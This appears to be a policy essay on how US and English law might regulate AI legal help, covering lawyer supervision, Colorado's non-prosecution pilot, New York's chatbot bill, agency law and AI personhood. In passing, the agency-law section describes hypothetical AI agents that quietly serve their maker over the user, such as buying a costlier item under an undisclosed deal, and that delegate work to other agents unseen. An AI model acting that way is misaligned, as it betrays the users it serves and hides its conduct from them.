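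Critics doubt that a lawyer can meaningfully supervise an AI agent that handles many cases. If the agent prepared 200 appeals a day and each took fifteen minutes to review carefully, reviewing one day's appeals would take fifty hours. In an eight-hour day, a single lawyer could give each appeal less than two and a half minutes, enough to check the name and date and perhaps read the first page. Michael Bartholomew, the Utah trademark lawyer, failed to keep up with a tiny fraction of that volume.

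Volume is only part of the difficulty. Meyers and Adler (2026) argue in *Who supervises the system?* that the legal profession built its supervision rules around people and tools with a limited function. An AI agent that chooses its own next steps fits neither category. They write that it "has no license to lose or judgment to train". The lawyer now has to supervise a system of delegated decisions. For example, a lawyer can read a draft and check every citation without learning that the agent found a helpful doctor's letter early on and left it out.

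Supporters reply that a lawyer can supervise an AI system without reading every document. The system tends to repeat its mistakes, so a lawyer who finds a fault in one letter can search for it in all the others and have the system corrected. Human staff make more varied mistakes, and correcting one paralegal does not correct the others. A firm can also keep a log of what the agent looked at and chose, and require it to stop for approval before any step that is hard to undo. California's approach similarly demands more oversight as autonomy increases.

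This reply works for common faults, but sampling is bad at catching rare ones. If 2 per cent of a firm's 1,000 monthly letters contain a serious error, a lawyer who reads fifty at random will find, on average, one of the twenty bad letters. In more than a third of months, the lawyer will find none. The other bad letters go out on clients' behalf without any lawyer having read them, even though a lawyer is legally responsible for them.

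To improve supervision, a regulator could require a lawyer to read every document in cases where a mistake would cause someone to lose their income or home, and let the lawyer check only a sample of reminders about unpaid invoices. It could also limit how many cases one person may supervise. The State Bar of California sets no such limit, though one would be much easier to enforce than a duty to supervise meaningfully. Either measure would raise costs, which is the other main complaint about this position.

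### Does it keep prices high?

Answering for an AI system adds the expense of a lawyer's time, insurance and compliance staff. The seller of an unlicensed AI agent that costs $20 a month has none of those expenses. Utah's committee found that lawyers run a significantly higher risk of regulatory action than non-lawyers who develop and sell AI tools for legal needs. A company that accepts responsibility may therefore have to charge more than a competitor that tells users to check everything themselves.

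Bar associations have tried to stop lawyers from keeping all the savings from AI. New York's has told lawyers not to bill clients for time AI saved or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Alabama's has warned against inflated bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. In California, hourly bills must reflect the time lawyers actually spend, and firms should normally absorb subscriptions to general AI tools as overhead, but lawyers may charge flat fees that take the time savings into account. These rules don't prevent firms from raising their hourly rates, so prices will fall mainly where firms have to compete for clients.

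American evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large effect. Utah's committee found that no firm with non-lawyer owners had demonstrated a measurable improvement in access to justice. But that finding mostly concerns ownership, and few firms in the pilot used advanced AI for the central legal work.

Garfield is a more encouraging example because it suggests that a regulated, insured firm need not be expensive. At its launch it charged about £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action and £50 for a claim form. Few solicitors could write to a debtor for £7.50, and many small businesses would otherwise have written off the debt. But Garfield handles small claims with standard documents, and its clients approve each step. A service that needed a lawyer's close attention in every case could not match its prices.

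Lower hourly costs would affect disability appeals differently, because a representative usually takes about a quarter of the claimant's back payments, up to a cap, and only if the claimant wins. The warehouse worker would not automatically pay less if an AI system did the drafting. However, a lawyer who needed six hours for an appeal instead of twenty could afford to accept cases with weaker evidence or smaller back payments, perhaps including hers. That might be worth more to her than a discount, since she may otherwise have no representative. The time saved would also give the lawyer a good reason to take three times as many cases.

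## Third position: an AI system may be a lay helper without a licence

Even if AI let every lawyer take three times as many cases, millions of Americans would still face legal problems without a lawyer. Supporters of the third position would let an AI system help these people even if no lawyer or regulated firm took responsibility for each piece of its work. The system would explain the procedure, suggest what to argue and draft the papers, as a knowledgeable friend does now. The person would still sign and file the papers and speak for themselves.

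### The case from need

*Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for state regulators, reports that American lawyers each do about 30 hours of unpaid legal work a year. They would each have to do more than 900 hours a year to offer some help to every household with a legal problem. More than 100 million people earn too much to qualify for legal aid but too little to hire a lawyer.

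Many people lose their cases without taking part. In some debt collection courts, as many as 95 per cent of cases end in a default judgment, which usually means that the debtor never answered, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). Such a debtor might get a hearing if someone explained the answer form and its deadline, even without a clever argument.

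Bednarz and colleagues argue that for most people the choice is between a tool and no help. That is less true in late 2026, when almost anyone can put a legal question to a general-purpose chatbot. The toolkit also contains a more current argument, that the rules on unauthorised practice deter the wrong companies. A small company that works with legal experts to build a tool for tenants facing eviction limits what the tool does for fear of prosecution, so tenants ask ChatGPT instead. Until Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026, nobody had brought an unauthorised-practice claim over a general-purpose AI tool.

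The rules also restrict the most useful kind of help, which is advice about a person's own case. Most American states let anyone explain traffic law in general but forbid unlicensed people to say how it applies to a particular driver. The Los Angeles Superior Court more than tripled the use of its traffic-ticket assistant by redesigning it to look up the user's own ticket and offer options for it.

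This restriction has sometimes protected lawyers more than clients. Bednarz and colleagues cite research by the Stanford law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and James Stone on the automobile clubs of the 1930s. The clubs handled tens of thousands of legal claims a year for members, with no documented evidence of harm, until bar associations used unauthorised-practice rules to drive them out.

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument from need in *Johnson v. Avery* (1969). Tennessee had punished a prisoner for helping other inmates write petitions to the courts. The Court held that the state could not enforce its ban unless it gave prisoners a reasonable alternative, because many could not write a petition themselves. But it allowed prisons to limit when and where inmates helped each other, and to punish those who took payment. The decision therefore supports a free tool better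 than one that costs $20 a month.

### Friends, volunteers and accredited representatives

English courts call a lay helper a McKenzie friend, after a divorce case from 1970. Levine McKenzie had lost his legal aid, and Ian Hanger, an Australian barrister who was not qualified in England, sat beside him to prompt him. The trial judge stopped Hanger from helping. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because McKenzie had a right to that help.

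Guidance that senior judges issued in 2010 lets a McKenzie friend take notes, help with the papers, offer moral support and quietly advise on any aspect of the case. The friend may not manage the case outside court, sign documents for the litigant, address the judge or question witnesses. A judge can let the friend speak, but should do so only for good reason. The friend should give the court a short CV, confirm that they have no stake in the case and accept a duty of confidentiality.

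A McKenzie friend needs no licence to advise because ordinary legal advice is not a reserved activity in England. The same advice could be unlawful in Colorado. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law (“UPL”) Issues* (2026) says non-lawyers generally cannot advise another person, choose or draft legal documents for them, or interpret the law as it applies to that person's situation.

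American agencies admit non-lawyers more readily than American courts do. The Colorado guide lists more than twenty federal bodies that may admit them, though a few were abolished long ago. Requirements vary widely. Non-lawyers who want to represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service usually have to pass an examination, while the federal maritime regulator requires a form, a fee and recommendations but no examination.

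Immigration law allows two kinds of non-lawyer to represent people. An accredited representative works or volunteers for a non-profit organisation that the Department of Justice has recognised, and must show good character and knowledge of immigration law. A "reputable individual", such as a friend, relative or member of the clergy, may help someone they already know, without payment. Anyone who routinely helps people with immigration cases is excluded from this second category, including "notarios", unlicensed consultants who sell immigration advice and have a long record of exploiting their customers.

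An AI company resembles a notario more than a friend, at least formally. The law tolerates unlicensed friends partly because their help is personal, unpaid and occasional, so a bad one can harm only a few people. An AI system helps strangers, often for money, and could give the same wrong answer to thousands of them in a week. Accredited representatives are a better model because they also help strangers routinely, and the government checks who the representatives are and what they know.

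### Which conditions software can meet

In December 2024, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted Recommendation 2024-7, which encourages federal agencies to let more non-lawyers assist or represent people, and to set qualifications and rules of conduct for them. Widman's study of fifteen agencies shows that these conditions vary widely, but most concern training, the scope of the work, ethics, character, the helper's relationship to the person being helped, or discipline.

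An AI system could meet a training requirement fairly easily. An agency could give it the examination it sets for non-lawyers and then several hundred practice cases, more than any human candidate would agree to complete. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the agency would have to retest the system after major updates.

A company can also limit an AI system to one form or one kind of benefit and keep a log to check whether it stayed within that limit, whereas nobody can check what a volunteer told a claimant in private. This is much harder with a general-purpose agent, which is marketed as able to attempt almost any task.

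Some ethics rules apply well to AI systems. For example, a company can instruct a system not to invent evidence and test whether the instruction works. Confidentiality depends more on the company, which decides how long to keep a user's medical history and whether to train on it. Conflicts of interest also depend more on the company, which might advise tenants while selling software to their landlords.

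The other conditions do not fit software yet. Social Security requires a representative to be generally known to have a good character and reputation, and a criminal record check would provide no information about an AI system. An agency could look at the product's record in earlier cases instead, but someone would have to collect and publish that record.

Trust between helper and person also differs when the helper is an AI system. A claimant's sister may know that the claimant plays down her pain in front of doctors, and would tell her to stop, but an AI system has only the information the user has given it or let it read. Users may also trust its answers more than they should because the answers are fluent.

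Agencies would have to discipline the company behind an AI system, which could lose customers. If agencies kept a public register of approved tools, the threat of removal might worry a company about as much as the threat of suspension worries a human representative. This would require new rules, because agencies' existing procedures ultimately apply to a human representative.

### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

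Under Colorado's court rules, a non-lawyer engages in unauthorised practice of law by owning or controlling a website, app or bot that interactively provides services involving legal judgment. The rule treats the company behind an AI system as the one practising law, even if the user thinks of the system as just an instrument.

Jessica Yates, who heads the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, told the ABA Journal that she and her colleagues first asked whether they could change that definition, then settled on a quicker option (*Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*). In September 2025 the office became the first American regulator to publish a general policy of not prosecuting unlicensed providers of legal help who meet certain conditions. Yates said the office designed the policy for people who represent themselves, for instance against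 a landlord or an insurance company.

The policy, which Bednarz and colleagues print in full, excludes any matter that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, apart from evictions. It also excludes matters that may involve a child's safety or the termination of someone's custody or parental rights. Most members of the drafting committee thought those cases too dangerous for unlicensed help, while a minority thought the need was too great to leave them out. Suspended and disbarred lawyers cannot use the policy.

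A provider must also involve a licensed lawyer, who either supervises the work or serves as a compliance officer who enforces quality procedures. The provider must tell users clearly that it is not a lawyer or a law firm and explain who can see their information. Users must acknowledge that they are not getting advice from a lawyer.

A provider loses the office's forbearance if there is evidence that it did any of the following:

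- claimed to a third party to represent someone, or told a user to hide its involvement
- advertised deceptively, guaranteed a result or called its services equal to a lawyer's
- harmed a user through gross negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct
- kept money for services it did not provide
- cost a user legal rights without having taken reasonable steps to warn of the risk
- prejudiced the administration of justice, for example by failing to take reasonable steps against invented cases

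The lawyer requirement puts Colorado partway between the second position and the third. The lawyer does not have to read the advice or take on the user as a client, so one compliance officer could cover a service with thousands of users. Participants in the workshops behind the toolkit still warned that the requirement could raise costs and bring back the protection of lawyers that the policy was meant to reduce. The lawyer may also be at risk, because the policy does not change the law and helping an unlicensed company give advice might breach the profession's ethics rules. Bednarz and colleagues say Colorado still needs to clarify this.

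The ban on claiming to represent anyone matters most for AI agents. Bednarz and colleagues say it is meant to ensure that users know they have no lawyer, but the text concerns what a provider tells third parties. A provider would probably fall outside the policy if its agent telephoned an insurer and said it represented a customer in a dispute over a claim, even if the customer fully understood the arrangement.

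The policy's protection is also limited in other ways. It does not have the force of law, and a later head of the office could withdraw it. Users can still sue, and other states can prosecute a company for offering the same tool to their residents. Colorado enforces these rules only through civil proceedings, but in most states unauthorised practice is also a crime, so a similar policy there would need the support of criminal prosecutors.

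Colorado calls the policy a pilot that will last no longer than three years, so it should expire by September 2028 unless the office renews it. The office promised a separate evaluation plan, which will need to be good because providers do not have to register or report anything. Utah's pilot was administratively burdensome, but it did collect data. If Colorado relies on complaints, it will mostly hear from users who realised something had gone wrong.

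The toolkit lists further conditions for other states to consider. Regulators could require insurance, which Colorado does not, and could make a tool direct users to a human professional when a case becomes too hard for it. They could also give a company time to fix an honest error before prosecuting it, and set rules to protect users when a service closes. One regulator wanted to exclude immigration because of the notarios.

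These conditions address a real problem. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims. A policy like Colorado's would not have covered that advertising, but it also would not have prevented customers from believing it.

### Changing the definition of legal practice

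The National Center for State Courts' paper offers states three options. They could amend their rules to allow vetted AI tools, subject to disclosure and data security requirements. They could test tools in a supervised pilot like Utah's. Or they could narrow the definition of unauthorised practice to cover only unlicensed people who present themselves as lawyers.

The last option would change the most. Anyone could give legal advice or draft documents for money, as long as they did not claim to be a lawyer. According to the paper, this freedom would apply outside the courtroom, but the proposed definition is looser because it restricts only people who hold themselves out as attorneys. Read literally, it would not stop someone who was open about not being a lawyer from arguing another person's case, although a judge could still refuse to hear them. A state that adopted the idea would need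 to restrict speaking in court separately, as England does.

Texas made a similar change for software more than twenty years ago. Parsons Technology sold a program that supplied legal forms and instructions, and a federal court held in 1999 that this was unauthorised practice of law. While the company's appeal was pending, the legislature excluded software from the definition of the practice of law if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who has advised on legal ethics and AI, recommends that other states copy Texas and add a few safeguards, such as a warning that conversations with the software are not confidential.

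A form-filling program from the 1990s gave every user roughly the same questions, and a customer could see what it did. An AI agent that picks the argument and drafts it does far more of what the Texas court had objected to. North Carolina is more cautious and lets interactive software generate legal documents only after a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed the software, though the lawyer need not stay involved. This review requirement works better for fixed templates than for a system that writes something new each time.

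In early 2026, Utah's reform committee was discussing an exemption for unlicensed AI tools. The exemption would protect a company more than Colorado's policy does, because it would make the company's conduct lawful rather than just a low priority for prosecutors. According to Bednarz and colleagues, the committee has recommended that the Utah Supreme Court make permanent rule changes, and one of its subcommittees works on AI and unauthorised practice. The committee has little local evidence, because Utah's pilot had not approved any service that worked without lawyers.

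### Is unlicensed legal advice protected speech?

States may have less choice about whether to allow unlicensed legal advice if it is protected speech. Upsolve, a non-profit that offers a free bankruptcy filing tool, wanted to train volunteers in New York to advise people whose creditors had sued them. The volunteers would explain whether and how to fill in the state's one-page answer form. They would not charge or go to court. Because New York could have prosecuted them for unauthorised practice of law, Upsolve and a Bronx pastor, John Udo-Okon, sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, in 2022, arguing that the First Amendment protected the advice.

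The trial judge agreed that they were likely to win and temporarily barred the state from enforcing its rules against them. A federal appeals court lifted that order in September 2025. It agreed that the rules restricted speech but found that they did so regardless of the message, so the trial judge had applied too strict a test. Under the correct test, New York has to show that its rules serve an important interest and do not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The appeals court returned *Upsolve v. James* to the trial court to apply that test, which left the volunteers without protection from enforcement and did not settle whether the rules pass.

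New York can argue that bad advice may cause a debtor to lose their defence. Upsolve can reply that a trained volunteer with a one-page form is much less dangerous than a default judgment, and that the state could require training instead of a law degree. The programme's narrow scope helps Upsolve but limits how much its case could support AI systems. A victory for volunteers who discuss one form would not establish that a company has a right to sell advice on every subject, or that an AI system's output counts as anyone's speech. It would give even less support to an AI system that files papers or makes phone calls for someone, because courts are more likely to treat those acts as conduct rather than speech.

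### New York's chatbot bill

While Upsolve's case continued, New York legislators considered a bill that would have moved the state in the opposite direction from Colorado. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), in April 2025. It applied to lawyers' work and to about a dozen other licensed fields, including medicine, nursing and engineering. The Senate printed a much narrower version in May 2026.

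| | Original text, April 2025 | Amended text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may not do | Let its chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be unlawful coming from an unlicensed person | Knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for an unlicensed person |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Compulsory, but no defence | Compulsory, but no defence |
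| Who can go to court | Anyone who suffered damage, with legal fees on top if the violation was wilful | The attorney general, who can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |
| Users who trick the chatbot | No exception | The company is not liable if a user deliberately got round its terms or safeguards |

Both versions of S7263 treat disclaimers differently from Colorado. In Colorado, a provider must disclaim being a lawyer to qualify for protection. Under S7263, a company must announce that its chatbot is not human, but it remains liable even if it does. Keeping the company liable makes sense for impersonation, since a small notice at the top of a page does not cancel a chatbot's claim to be an attorney. It made less sense in the original bill, which also covered chatbots that had never claimed to be anything other than chatbots.

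In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez argued for holding machines to the same standard as people. Someone who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice commits a crime, so she wanted people to be able to seek damages when a chatbot did the same. She also said that users could still ask a chatbot for general information and advice if it did not present itself as a licensed professional.

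Her description in March did not match the bill's text at the time, which applied whether or not the chatbot pretended to be anyone. A builder of Roxanne, a chatbot that gives New York tenants plain-language guidance, wrote in City Limits that the bill would make such tools illegal. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Reason (2026) that it was "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst". Clark (2026) reported in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, predicted frivolous lawsuits.

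Some of the criticism went too far. Even the original text prohibited only what an unlicensed person could not lawfully do, so a chatbot could have explained what an eviction notice is. But nobody knows exactly where lawful information ends and legal advice begins. Human helpers can tolerate that vagueness because regulators rarely pursue people for casual advice. It would have been much more expensive for a company if every disappointed user had a right to sue.

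In the *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's AI committee supported the bill's aim but asked legislators to start with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake. It also objected to a rule requiring the chatbot notice to be at least as large as the largest text on the website. The amended bill keeps that rule and the full list of professions.

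The amendment meets the main objections. Roxanne appears to be safe as long as it does not pose as a lawyer, and users can no longer sue under the bill. They can only complain to the attorney general, so the bill no longer offers the remedy that Gonzalez had emphasised. The bill does not define "impersonate". A chatbot calling itself "your attorney" would clearly count as impersonation, but an unsigned letter in a lawyer's style probably would not.

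The bill had not become law by December 2026. A Senate committee approved the original text 6–0 in February, according to StateScoop, but on 5 June the Senate sent the amended version to its Rules Committee, where the bill had also ended up in June 2025. LegiScan's *NY S07263* lists no later action. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which has the same operative text, reached the floor calendar on 1 June. New York's two-year legislative session closes at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both houses pass it in December.

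### Where help ends in the disability appeal

The English rules on McKenzie friends and Colorado's policy both depend heavily on whom the helper is talking to. A helper may say a great deal to the person with the case, but may not speak to the institution on that person's behalf. This rule is easier to apply than the distinction between information and advice, and it suits an AI agent fairly well.

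Suppose the warehouse worker's agent reads her file and notices that the agency overlooked a surgeon's note saying she cannot lift more than ten pounds. The agent tells her, explains why the limit matters under the agency's rules and drafts a paragraph about it. Under the third position, all of this counts as help. Widman would count the tailored advice as more than assistance, and many states would call it legal practice if a neighbour did it. In Colorado, a company that met the other conditions could offer this service without much fear of the state regulator, because her appeal involves neither imprisonment nor a child.

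She then asks the agent to request a later hearing date. If she reads and approves the message before the agent sends it, the agent is a messenger. The hearing office replies and asks why she missed a medical examination in March. If the agent answers in its own words, it has started to represent her, even if the answer is true. It should pass the question to her, draft an answer if she wants one, and wait for her response. An agent that can send email by itself needs a firm rule about this, because the office's question will look like one more message in the same conversation.

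The distinction between helping her and arguing for her is weakest for long documents. If she signs a twelve-page argument that she cannot follow, the agent has in effect argued her case, although formally she argued it herself. A human friend who helps a litigant can do the same. A well-designed tool could make this less likely by keeping the grounds short and asking her to confirm the facts behind each one before she signs. On a bad day she may be too ill to do even that, and then she needs someone with the authority to act for her. A lay helper does not have that authority.

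## Fourth position: a person's consent can make an AI system their agent

The warehouse worker could give that authority to her nephew by signing a form with him. Supporters of the fourth position think she should be able to give it to an AI agent the same way, because it is her case and she bears most of the risk. Social Security would accept the nephew without testing him on disability law, so it seems odd to refuse a system that knows the law far better and she has deliberately chosen.

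The position combines two claims. The first is that her consent gives the AI agent power to commit her, for instance by accepting a later start date for her disability. The second is that the agency must then deal with the AI agent as it would with the nephew. The law of agency covers the first claim in detail but covers little of the second.

### What makes someone an agent

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a person becomes an agent when a principal shows that they want that person to act for them and under their control, and the person agrees. The agent does not have to be paid.

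An agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Instructions to AI agents usually leave out similar details.

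Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Suppose a driver tells her insurer that her brother will settle her claim, and privately tells him to accept nothing below $4,000. He accepts $2,500. He had no actual authority to accept so little, but the insurer reasonably believed he could agree to a figure, so she is probably bound and has to claim the $1,500 difference from him. If she dismisses him, she should also tell the insurer, because his apparent authority lasts as long as the insurer can reasonably believe he still acts for her.

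Agents must also be loyal. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent with $10,000 to buy 100 widgets finds them for $9,000 and may not keep the difference. A principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the agent has disclosed the facts that matter, and only for a particular transaction or an expected type of transaction. A vague clause about business partners in an AI company's terms of service would probably not meet these requirements.

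### Why a computer program does not qualify

The Restatement's drafters wrote that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", a comment quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025). Kleinberger (2011) gives the same rule in a textbook on agency, stating that a program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. In England, a High Court judge took a similar view in a 2007 tax case about software that arranged insurance automatically.

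The rule follows partly from the Restatement's wording. Any "person" can ordinarily act as an agent, and the law does not count a program as a person. An agent must also agree to serve. An AI agent can produce the words "I agree to act for you", but a human who agrees takes on duties, which a program cannot owe. The driver cannot sue the program for her $1,500, and it has no money to pay her.

Supporters can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that a 15-year-old can be an agent. Under the Restatement, an agent's legal capacity affects what the agent may owe, but even an agent who owes very little can bind the principal. Someone who sends a penniless teenager to buy a bicycle must pay for it. Agency law already allows agents who cannot pay for their mistakes, although a court can at least question the teenager.

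The words "at present" allow for change. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents, but cites scholars on both sides. Matthew Scherer points out that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to defy instructions. Anthony Bellia thinks a relationship with a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Drawing on Samir Chopra and Laurence White, Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law might grow stronger as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman objects that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so agency law would stop helping once an AI system was no longer under its user's control.

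Suppose the driver's AI agent accepts $2,500 after she told it to hold out for $4,000. If the AI agent is her instrument, the acceptance is her own act and binds her, unless she can rely on the law of mistake. If the AI agent were a legal agent, and she had done nothing to make the insurer think it could settle, she would not be bound. The insurer could normally recover its loss from the agent, because anyone who acts as an agent implicitly promises that they have authority. But an AI agent could not pay, so the insurer would bear the loss. In such cases, recognising AI systems as legal agents would shift losses caused by a user's software from the user to other people.

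*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, describes one proposal to amend agency law so that programs count as agents. It also notes that the debate relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal traditions, such as civil and religious law.

### How machines make contracts anyway

For decades, software has been able to commit its users to contracts without being their agent. The main American source of this rule is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

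The statute defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a human reviewing it. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they had agreed to. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and processes the shipment. Both companies are bound, because their decision to program and use the machines counts as the necessary intention. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7014. Automated transaction contracts* is one state's version of this rule.

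An electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Under the official comments, it is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Still, the statute is awkward support for the fourth position, because it lets an AI system commit its user only by treating the system as a tool, as the strictest view also does.

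The statute offers only narrow protection against mistakes. Someone who enters the wrong quantity while dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if that agent provided no way to correct the error. The rule does not obviously help a person whose own AI agent misinterpreted her instructions.

### Why public bodies can refuse

The contract rule applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer their agreement from their conduct. A bookseller that takes orders through a website has clearly agreed, but having an email address is hardly enough to show that a benefits office has agreed to negotiate with a claimant's software.

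The statute defines a transaction to cover governmental affairs, but an optional part lets each state agency, or a designated official, decide how far to accept electronic records and signatures. Agencies may also set criteria for any third party that helps someone file. An agency might therefore buy office chairs through an automated system and still require appeals on paper. The E-SIGN Act, the federal statute on electronic signatures, has a similar gap. Its validity rules do not cover court papers such as briefs and pleadings, according to the text on govinfo, a US government website.

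These exceptions concern electronic paperwork, which most courts and agencies now accept in large quantities. The more important difference is that a seller needs to know that the buyer is bound and will pay, while a judge who receives an appeal also needs a responsible person to vouch for it. Under agency law itself, if the law requires a person to do something themselves, it does not count if an agent does it for them. The worker cannot have her nephew swear an oath in her place, so she could not have an AI agent do it either.

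Mistakes before a public body are also harder to undo. A bank can often reverse a purchase that an AI agent should not have made, as Riedl and Desai point out, but a claimant who gives up her right to a hearing may never get it back.

However, the comparison with shopping also supports the worker in one respect. If one shop turns away a customer's AI agent, the customer can try another, but the worker has only one Social Security Administration to deal with. Its refusal therefore harms her more and needs a better justification.

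### Whose agent would it be?

Even if an institution honoured a person's choice of an AI agent, a commercial agent might not be working for that person. Riedl and Desai describe a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. Her AI agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. She gets the item within her limit and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty.

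A company can build this conflict into the system's instructions. OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, then the product developer's, then the user's. Riedl and Desai see no disloyalty when a seller's own chatbot declines to discuss a competitor's products, because the chatbot works for the seller. The same ranking is much harder to defend for a system that a person has appointed to act for her. If its maker sold advertising to insurers, for example, she could not be sure it would bargain hard with them.

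Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to their users within the law. They also want AI agents to disclose whom they act for, so that the other side can decide whether to deal with them. But they do not want courts to apply agency law to software as if the software were human. Their 2026 article uses agency law to identify harms and relies heavily on engineering to prevent them. Online shops, for instance, receive orders through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange requests under fixed rules. An API can require a login and proof of payment, so an order that the user cannot afford fails.

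That works well for shopping. A filing system can also check the claimant's login, but it can't check whether her argument is honest or whether she wanted to make it.

Kolt is less confident that rewards, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on AI agents. A bonus may have no effect on an AI agent, the agent may act too fast for its user to follow, and it has no money for a court to take. An AI agent may also pass part of the job to another AI agent without the user knowing. Kolt calls for rules that divide liability among the people who design, operate and use these systems, and for ways to make what AI agents do easier to see.

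Kolt also wants AI agents to take account of people other than their users, which is a real departure from the fourth position. An AI agent that pursued only the worker's interests might send the hearing office a letter every day, which might please her but not the other claimants waiting for a hearing.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) come closer to the fourth position. They contrast "platform agents", which serve the technology companies that control them, with "agent advocates", which serve only the user. They expect platform agents to win by default, because the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media already have the customers, data and money. An agent advocate could run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what it did with her information.

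Kapoor and colleagues suggest that competition regulators could stop platforms from blocking AI agents, and perhaps require platforms to provide APIs for properly authorised ones. That would come close to a duty to honour the user's choice, though it would bind only businesses. The researchers also suggest giving each AI agent a credential that links its actions to a person or company answerable for them, so the user's consent alone would still not be enough.

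They admit that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent reliably loyal. A company that serves its users at first may later stop doing so, and many people may prefer a platform's product because it is convenient. Their worry about platforms seems justified, since Meta's Muse already phones insurers for its users.

### California's authorised agents

California already makes businesses deal with a representative whom a consumer has chosen. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, residents can appoint an authorised agent to ask a business what personal information it holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. The regulations define an authorised agent as a natural person or a business entity, so an AI agent does not qualify in its own right, but the company that runs it can.

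The proof a business may demand depends on the request. If an agent asks to see, correct or delete data, the business may ask for the consumer's signed permission. It may also make the consumer verify her identity or confirm the permission directly. It cannot demand any of this if she has given the agent a power of attorney under the state's probate law, but it cannot require her to grant one.

If the agent only asks the business to stop selling her data, signed permission is enough. Honda's American subsidiary agreed to pay $632,500 in March 2025 to settle a case brought by the state's privacy regulator, partly because it had made consumers confirm such requests themselves. The difference makes sense because an impostor can do serious damage by obtaining someone's data but very little by stopping its sale.

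For that simplest request, a consumer does not need to appoint anyone. Her browser can send every website a signal that means "do not sell my data", and businesses covered by the law must treat it as a valid request. The browser is only an instrument, but it probably reaches more businesses in a day than a human representative could in a month. The signal works because the regulations specify exactly what it means. A benefits agency could accept a similar signal for simple requests, such as one for a copy of a claimant's file, once it had checked who was asking.

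California can be permissive about who may act for someone making a privacy request because the request needs no argument and the business receiving it is not judging a dispute. A tribunal that had to accept any company a claimant chose would have to rely on that company's account of the facts, and the claimant's opponent might have to as well.

### Making the AI system a legal person

The most ambitious version of the fourth position would make AI systems legal persons, able to hold rights and owe duties in their own name, as companies can. This would answer the objection that only a person can be an agent. If an AI system could also own property, the driver's insurer could claim against that property when the system exceeded its authority. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agents buy data, negotiate licences and go to court when a supplier fails to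 deliver, although the law still puts significant obstacles in their way.

Scholars who favour legal rights for AI mainly have concerns other than benefits claimants. According to Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that private-law rights would encourage AI systems to cooperate with humans. Lawrence Solum considered legal personhood for AI in 1992 and decided that the technology did not yet justify it. In 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised some form of legal personality as a possible, though radical, response to harms for which nobody is liable. Desai and Riedl, however, worry that treating software as a legal agent helps people who want to claim it is conscious.

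At least three American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood in 2024. Legislators seem to have been at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of lakes and rivers as about AI. Utah has still approved legal services that use AI under its pilot, so a state can let AI do legal work without making it a person.

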